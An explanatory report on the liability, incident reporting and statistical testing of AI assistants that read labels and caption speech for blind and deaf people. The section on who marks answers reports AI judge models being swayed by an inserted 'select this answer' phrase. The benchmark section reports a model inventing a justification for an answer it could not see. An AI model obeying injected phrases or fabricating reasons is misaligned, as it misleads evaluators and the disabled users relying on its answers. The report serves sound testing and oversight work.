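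The EU's new product liability rules cover products put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date set in the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. Replacing the model behind an app could be such an update. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, while five countries had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

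American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether an app is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims proceed against the chatbot app Character.AI where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. Under that distinction, a court could treat a misread label as a matter of either the assistant's design or the ideas in its output.

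### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, including accuracy and record keeping, on systems it classes as high-risk. Those duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). For stand-alone high-risk systems, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 (National Law Review). For AI in products such as medical devices, they start in 2028.

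Most perception assistants will probably stay outside the high-risk class even then. The act lists uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, but not describing images to blind people or captioning speech. It does list emotion recognition, so an app that infers anger from a face may face stricter rules than one that reads prescriptions aloud. An assistant can also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A maker that keeps its app out of that group avoids both the duties for those devices and the high-risk duties that come with them.

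### False claims about accuracy

Consumer protection law applies to what a company promises. The closest precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) January 2025 case against accessiBe, which sells a website plug-in. The company had advertised that the plug-in could make any website conform to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). According to the FTC, the plug-in failed to do so for some sites, and accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent. The final order required accessiBe to pay $1 million and stop making misleading claims (FTC).

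The commission considers it deceptive to overstate what an AI product can do without adequate evidence, and the same would apply to a description app. A company that advertised "reads any medicine label accurately" would need tests to support the claim. A phrase like "Confidence in every step" is much harder to challenge because it contains no measurable claim.

This gives companies a reason to stay vague. A company that publishes an error rate risks a complaint if the rate proves wrong, while one that publishes just a general warning makes no accuracy claim to test. Only a duty to publish error rates would remove that advantage.

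### Who collects reports of errors

No authority or company appears to publish a register of errors by assistants for blind and deaf people. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the two main general collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Anyone can submit a case to either, but reporting is voluntary and unrewarded. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 905 in AIAAIC in May 2024, across all kinds of AI.

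For an error to appear in an incident database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and judged relevant (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). Suppose 1,000 people take a wrong dose because of an app. If half notice, half of those trace the mistake to the app, 40% of those still have the app's answer and 10% of those report it, the database would receive ten reports. It would have no record of the other 990 cases, including the 500 that nobody noticed.

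Companies have their own channels for user feedback. Lookout users can rate its answers with a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI can find the record of a conversation if a user's complaint includes its identification number, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Be My Eyes gives an address in its terms for reporting abuse or misuse, but that passage does not mention wrong descriptions. Google puts a feedback button on each sound alert, so users can report a false alarm with it but not a smoke alarm the phone missed, because a missed alarm produces no alert.

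The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A fatal overdose caused by a model's error could qualify, but the developer can only report incidents it knows about. The app maker would have to learn of the error from the user and tell the developer.

Alharbi and colleagues found that blind people wanted to contest and improve wrong answers directly. To do this, they need a report button that works with a screen reader and sends the photo, the answer and the app version together. They should be able to report a suspicion without proving it, since proof often requires sight. Deaf signers should be able to report in sign language.

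Apps should keep records for longer because users may discover an error late. Lookout deletes its list of recent results when the user closes the app, and Be My AI's "Keep" button helps only someone who already suspects that a chat will matter. An app could offer to keep answers about medicines on the user's phone for a year, so that the company doesn't hold them. A phone could also log sounds that almost triggered an alert, so that a deaf person who later learns of a missed alarm from a neighbour could send the log for that hour. Saving a phone call is harder, because the other person may have to agree to a recording.

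Users can't report errors they never discover, so someone else has to look for them. With users' permission, app makers could have sighted reviewers check a random sample of answers against the photos. Pharmacists could ask blind patients who run out of tablets early or late how they read the label. When a company confirms that its app misreads a certain box, it could alert everyone who has photographed that box. The app could do this on the user's phone by checking its stored answers against a list of known errors. The man with the tablets might then learn of his double dose after a few days instead of six weeks.

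## How to test an assistant against a stated requirement

A court could more easily decide whether one wrong dose in 1,000 makes an app defective if it could compare the app's test results with a published limit the app had to meet. The limit can't be a word like "accurate", because two honest testers could apply it to the same app and disagree.

### The parts of a requirement

A complete requirement has eight parts, shown here for reading a medicine label and for captioning a medical appointment. All the figures are illustrative.

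| Part | Medicine label | Medical appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | State the name, strength and dosing instruction on a packaged medicine | Show the patient what the doctor and nurse say |
| Users | Blind adults who can't read print and take their own photos | Deaf adults who hear no speech and read English fluently |
| Conditions | English labels on boxes and bottles, home lighting, up to three photos | Phone on the desk, two to four speakers, varied accents, drug names |
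| Error counted | A wrong name, strength or instruction | A believable caption that changes, invents or drops a clinical statement |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000 readings | 1 in 1,000 clinical statements, with 95% of captions within three seconds |
| Confidence level | 95% | 95% |
| Allowed abstention | 5% of legible labels | 2% of audible statements |
| On failure | The app stops stating doses and offers a human reader until it passes a new test | The clinic provides a human captioner or interpreter until the software passes a new test |

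The limit on abstention stops an app from passing by refusing to read most labels. A developer might also attach "this may be wrong" to every answer, so an answer with a warning should count as an abstention. The limit on delay stops caption software from gaining accuracy by waiting too long.

The caption limit is set per clinical statement, meaning a sentence that contains a diagnosis, a dose or an instruction. A limit on wrong words would give a missing "not" the same weight as a missing "the". If an appointment contains 20 clinical statements, software that just meets the limit makes one serious error in every 50 appointments. A patient who sees a doctor once a month would encounter one about every four years.

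Both limits assume that users notice none of these errors, so the error ceiling equals the tolerable rate. An app that reads a million labels a year at this limit still gets 1,000 wrong. Pharmacists and blind people might reasonably demand a limit of 1 error in 10,000 labels, but the test would then have to be ten times as long.

The last row matters because organisations can ignore a requirement that has no consequences. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) tells organisations to halt an AI system that no longer meets accessibility or equity criteria until they fix the problem or retire the system. If a description app fails at reading medicine doses, it is better to halt only that task, because halting the whole app would also stop it from reading soup tins.

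### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose an app reads n labels in a test and gets them all right. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because an app that seldom makes mistakes can get through a short test by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. An app with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. Solving for p gives

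p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error.

Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant had. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it to plan a sample of 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the label test would need about 4,600 trials without a failure.

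Most research on perception assistants uses far fewer test questions than this. Even if the app in the Cornell diary study had answered all 549 answerable questions correctly, that would have supported an upper limit on its error rate of only about 1 in 180. Few of those questions were about medicine.

A longer test can also allow some errors. The last column of this table shows how often an app would pass if its true error rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit.

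| Errors allowed | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that the better app passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |

An app that meets the limit comfortably will thus fail the shortest test more than three times out of four. Its developer has good reason to pay for a longer test, but must choose the length before the test starts. A developer who could add trials after each error, or start again, would eventually pass by luck. An app with an error rate just above 1 in 1,000 has nearly a 5% chance of passing the shortest test. If its developer runs ten such tests, the app has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. The tester should therefore register each test in advance and publish the failures.

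### Many photos from few people

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Photos from one person are not independent, because they are taken with the same phone, in the same lighting and with the same way of holding the camera, and they often show the same few medicines. If the app can read one photo, it can probably read the next.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent trials a sample is worth. If each person takes m photos, the effective number of trials is roughly

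n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). Even a small ρ makes a large difference when each person takes many photos. This table assumes a ρ of 0.05 and no errors.

| People | Photos each | Total photos | Effective trials | Limit supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 188 | 1 in 63 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,069 | 1 in 690 |
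| 435 | 10 | 4,350 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The ρ for medicine labels is unknown, so a tester would have to estimate it from a pilot study. The same correction applies to 3,000 photos of 20 boxes or 3,000 clinical statements from five doctors.

In the Cornell study, participants made between 5 and 62 diary entries each, and the five most active people made 43% of all entries. When Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues calculated how common each goal was, they adjusted for this so that heavy users would not dominate. The 22.2% error rate they report weights every answer equally, so it reflects heavy users' habits more than light users'.

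### What to test on

The photos should come from blind people, because sighted people's photos are too good. Liu and colleagues report that the footage blind and low-vision people recorded for their video benchmark often has something covering the lens, bad exposure or an upside-down picture. Sighted testers could imitate these faults but would have to guess how often each occurs.

A photo alone is not enough to grade an answer, because if the print is blurred, the scorer can't read the dose either. The tester could send participants empty boxes with known labels, so that the scorer can record both what is on the label and whether the photo shows it. If an app answers "200 mg" from an illegible photo of a 200 mg box, the test should not count this lucky guess as a success.

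Some test cases should be unanswerable, such as a medicine box whose strength faces away from the camera or is hidden under a pharmacy sticker. These cases need their own error limit because they may be too rare in ordinary use to affect the total much. If an app declines all 300 such cases in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 1% of cases like them. The test should also include legible photos of the same boxes, so that the app can't pass by declining anything unusual. Scorers need a written rule for what counts as unanswerable. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' example, a photo of a cat can show whether it is asleep but not what emotion it feels.

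Guessing can also inflate the score on legible photos. If nearly all the boxes of one painkiller in the test are 500 mg, a model can get the strength right without reading anything. Running the same test without the pictures shows how much of the score comes from guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 522 of its tasks. The score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so guessing accounts for little of the model's performance. In one task that it passed without the picture, the model had to say whether a musician could touch the orchestra's director without standing up. It answered "No" and explained that the director was too far away, although it could not see the distance.

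The control run also shows why one attempt per item is too few. Without pictures, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. A tester should run each photo several times and count the reading as wrong if any attempt gives a wrong dose, because a user hears only one attempt and can't choose which. Repeated runs of the same photo don't add to the number of independent trials, though.

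For captions, the nearest equivalent to a blind person's photo is a recording of a real appointment. Actors reading a script tend to finish their sentences and wait their turn, while a real doctor may say "one in the morning, no, sorry, the evening" as the patient's husband talks over them. Appointments are very private, so some patients will refuse to be recorded. A fair substitute is an unscripted role-play between real doctors and deaf people, with a list of drugs and doses to cover. The tester needs many doctors with a range of accents, for the reasons given above.

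Each language needs its own test with labels in that language. Translated questions, like those Karamolegkou and colleagues used for 34 languages, are not enough on their own. Testing those 34 languages and English at 3,000 trials each would take 105,000 trials. A developer can instead claim to meet the requirement only in the languages it has tested, and have the app tell users of other languages that the claim does not cover theirs.

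Testers should also include objects from different countries. Karamolegkou and colleagues looked at 100 captions from each of two leading models, for pictures with cultural content, and found that about a third were accurate but generic. In their example, the caption describes a South Korean 500 won coin as "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight". A test that counts only false statements would pass this caption, even though it omits the currency and value, which a blind person sorting change needs to know.

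### Why one average is not enough

The results should be separate for each task. Liu and colleagues' benchmark gives one overall score per model, and GPT-5 came first with 28.8. These are results for three of the commercial models' tasks, along with one specific kind of warning:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 28.8 | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| Answering questions | 62.9 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
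| Guiding the user step by step | 51.7 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Unprompted warnings and reminders | 21.9 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Pedestrian traffic lights only | 8.7 | 13.3 | 28.7 |

A blind person who chose the model with the best overall score would get the one that did worst of the three at pedestrian lights. All three models are now old, but an average can mislead in the same way about newer ones.

Accessibility Standards Canada requires organisations to report separate results for disabled people. Nearly all users of a perception assistant are disabled, so its results need to be divided further. Useful groups include people with no sight and people with low vision, beginners and experts, and patients whose doctors have different accents. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If beginners account for 300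 of 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1%, ten times the bound for the whole sample. The tester must either recruit more beginners or state that the requirement is unproven for them.

### Who marks the answers

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to a clean test of an assistant. If scorers catch only a share g of the errors, the bound rises from 3/n to about

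3/(g × n)

If scorers catch half of the errors, 3,000 trials in which they find none support an upper limit on the error rate no lower than 1 in 500. A tester can measure g, the fraction of errors that scorers catch, by planting known errors among the answers and counting how many the scorers find.

The results from Zhao and colleagues are a strong reason for caution about AI scorers. The best model they tested named barely half of the planted faults, and it identified both faults in only 20.6% of the samples that had two. When GPT-5.4 judged the same sample three times, all three verdicts agreed in 65.9% of cases. Weaker models were also easy to manipulate. When the researchers added a phrase such as "select this answer" to faulty answers, the five downloadable models preferred the faulty answer in 34% to 60% of cases, whichever order the answers came in.

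When Zhao and colleagues gave AI scorers a checklist of faults and tools for extracting evidence from the video, the scorers' accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, a real but small gain. Answers about a medicine label are easier to mark, since ordinary software can compare the stated dose with the known one. Two people can then check the answers that the software can't match. For captions, people who hear well should mark the clinical statements against the recording, and a clinician should decide whether a changed word matters.

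### What users' ratings measure

Users can rate an assistant fairly well even when it often gives false information, so their ratings can't replace testing, though they are much easier to collect. In the Cornell study, participants rated their trust in the app's information at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13, although the app gave false information in response to 22.2% of answerable questions.

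These figures don't directly contradict each other, because participants rated whole diary entries, about a third of which contained no question, and the app's first descriptions were mostly right. But people can't mark down errors they don't notice. Only 26 of the 446 trust ratings were in the lowest two categories. According to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, these typically came from participants who found the mistake at once, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. In one case, the app had given the wrong position for a button on a car stereo. A person who hears the wrong strength for a box of tablets would not find the mistake at once and may give the app the highest rating.

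Ratings fall when users notice faults. In the same group's earlier study, average satisfaction with the older captioning app was only 2.76 out of 5. Ratings are also the right measure of some things, such as whether answers are too long. One participant complained that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth", a problem that a count of wrong answers would not show.

The same limit applies when caption readers rate their own understanding, as Thompson and colleagues asked viewers to do. A viewer who read "can" when the speaker said "can't" would sincerely report having understood. A test for clinics should ask questions with known answers, such as "May you take these tablets with milk?" A wrong answer from someone who rated their understanding highly is useful evidence of which errors readers miss.

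### Tests of outcomes

A test of outcomes measures what happens to the user, including whether the assistant helps them do what they set out to do. Marking answers for correctness doesn't show this, because a correct answer may arrive too late or describe a position in a way the user can't follow, and a user may recover from a wrong answer.

A recent example is a trial of Mobilio, a navigation app from Harvard University. The user wears a phone on the chest and hears beeps that indicate which way to steer. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* reports that 14 volunteers from a centre for blind people in Massachusetts walked a planned outdoor route and an indoor obstacle course twice, once with Google Maps and a white cane and once with Mobilio and the cane. Nine were blind and five had a visual impairment, according to Nature Asia's *AI smartphone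 app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026).

| Measure | Change with Mobilio |
|---|---|
| Time on the outdoor route | 13% less |
| Spoken corrections on the outdoor route | about 72% fewer |
| Contacts on the obstacle course | 41% fewer |
| Time on the obstacle course | about 17% more |

Comparing each person with themselves made sense, because blind people differ greatly in how fast and confidently they walk. The reduction in contacts is large, but people may bump into fewer things with any aid if they walk more slowly. Another run at the slower pace with only the cane would help separate the effect of the aid from the effect of walking slowly. Harvard's announcement includes the reduction in contacts but not the extra time. A requirement should therefore specify, before the trial begins, which outcomes the tester must publish. It should also define a contact, since a cane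 works by touching things and a tap with the cane is much less serious than a blow to the head.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. Google Maps gives directions but doesn't detect obstacles, so it is easy to beat on an obstacle course. NYU Langone Health instead compared its own app, UNav, with directions given in person. In a study of 20 blind or low-vision people, UNav did better on several measures, including travel time, wrong turns and cane contacts.

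Neither trial could establish how often such an app leads to a serious accident. The rule of three is meant for samples of more than 30, so a trial with 14 people needs the exact formula. If nobody in that trial has a serious fall, the true risk per person could still be as high as 19%. Developers would need a much larger or longer trial to rule out rare injuries. Nature Asia reports that the Mobilio researchers want tests in more places and weather conditions, and over longer periods.

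A longer trial is planned for VIS4ION, a wearable aid. According to a registry entry reproduced on the website Syfrah, one group will use the device for six months and then go without it for six, while the other group does the reverse. Swapping the order keeps practice from favouring either condition, though people who learn a route with the device may still remember it when they no longer have the device.

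The same approach would work for the two requirements above. Blind participants could use the app to set out a day's doses from several boxes of dummy tablets, and a pharmacist could check the tray. On another day they would do the same task with their usual method, such as a talking label or a neighbour's help. To test captions, deaf patients could have two simulated appointments, one with captions and one with an interpreter, and explain after each what they should take and when. The comparison is essential because patients misunderstand doctors even when every word reaches them. The methoxyflurane study added a comparison group for a similar reason, because its researchers expected some patients to have liver problems anyway.

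Each outcome trial takes hours of a person's time, so running thousands of them would take too long. A practical plan would use a large test of the assistant's answers to check the limit on rare, grave errors, and a small outcome trial to find problems that an answer key wouldn't reveal.

### After release

A test result applies to the version tested. Many apps send their photos to a model on another company's servers, and that company can change the model without visibly changing the app. The app maker can also change the model's instructions, the size to which the app shrinks photos, or the filter that removes sensitive content. Any of these changes could make an app that had read 6s correctly start reading some of them as 8s. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues specified a dated version of GPT-4o, so they knew which model had produced their results. A requirement should oblige app makers to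 specify a dated version too, and to retest before switching to another.

Retesting can take less work than the first test because the tester can run the saved photos through the new version and compare its answers with the old ones. If 2,950 of 3,000 readings are identical, people need to check only the 50 that changed. But developers may tune the app to photos they have seen, so the tester should keep the set secret and replace part of it each time. Saved photos also can't show how users respond to new directions for aiming the camera, which is a reason to repeat the outcome trial after a major redesign.

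Smaller checks between tests can catch sudden failures. Suppose a tester checks 300 medicine readings each month, from different consenting users. If an update has raised the error rate to 1%, the chance of finding at least one error is 95%. If the rate has only doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the chance is 45%. An app exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 will also produce at least one error in about a quarter of the months, so a single error should trigger a larger test rather than an immediate ban. Counting complaints cannot replace these checks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a drug's side effect is.

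The people who test an app should gain nothing if it passes. The American regulator has asked whether relay providers should test themselves. Under the Canadian standard, before an organisation completes the purchase of an AI system, neutral experts with no financial, personal or professional stake in the outcome must verify that the system meets accessibility and equity criteria. The contract must also let the buyer halt or end it if performance falls below those criteria. People who download an app have no such contract, so they depend more on published results. For each task, these results should give the app version, the date, the number of people and trials, the abstention rate and every serious error.

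The Canadian standard also requires organisations to pay disabled people fairly for testing, and to set thresholds for unacceptable harm together with national disability organisations. Paying people also improves the test, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts who already know how to use these apps. The Gallaudet researchers paid participants each time they completed the survey. A focus group had helped the researchers choose the programme types, clip lengths and question wording. Deaf and blind people should have a similar say in which tasks a requirement covers, since engineers may not think of testing a washing machine dial or a blue stain on cheese.

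The test is affordable for a company of any size and costs little compared with developing such an app. Paying 435 blind people $50 each to take ten photos would cost $21,750. If two scorers each spend a minute on every one of the 4,350 readings, they need 145 hours, which costs $4,350 at $30 an hour. Sending out the boxes and running the test would add to this, and each further language or task needs its own budget.

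Money can't solve the problem for very small groups, because a country may not have 435 deafblind people who read medicine labels through a braille display and are willing to take part. Under the Canadian standard, a lack of quantifiable certainty is no reason to delay protection when there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm. A regulator could therefore accept a smaller test for such a group, with 60 people and ten photos each. At the same ρ of 0.05, a clean result would support a limit of about 1 in 140. The app could keep reading labels to these users, but it would have to give them that limit and offer to have a pharmacist confirm each dose by text.
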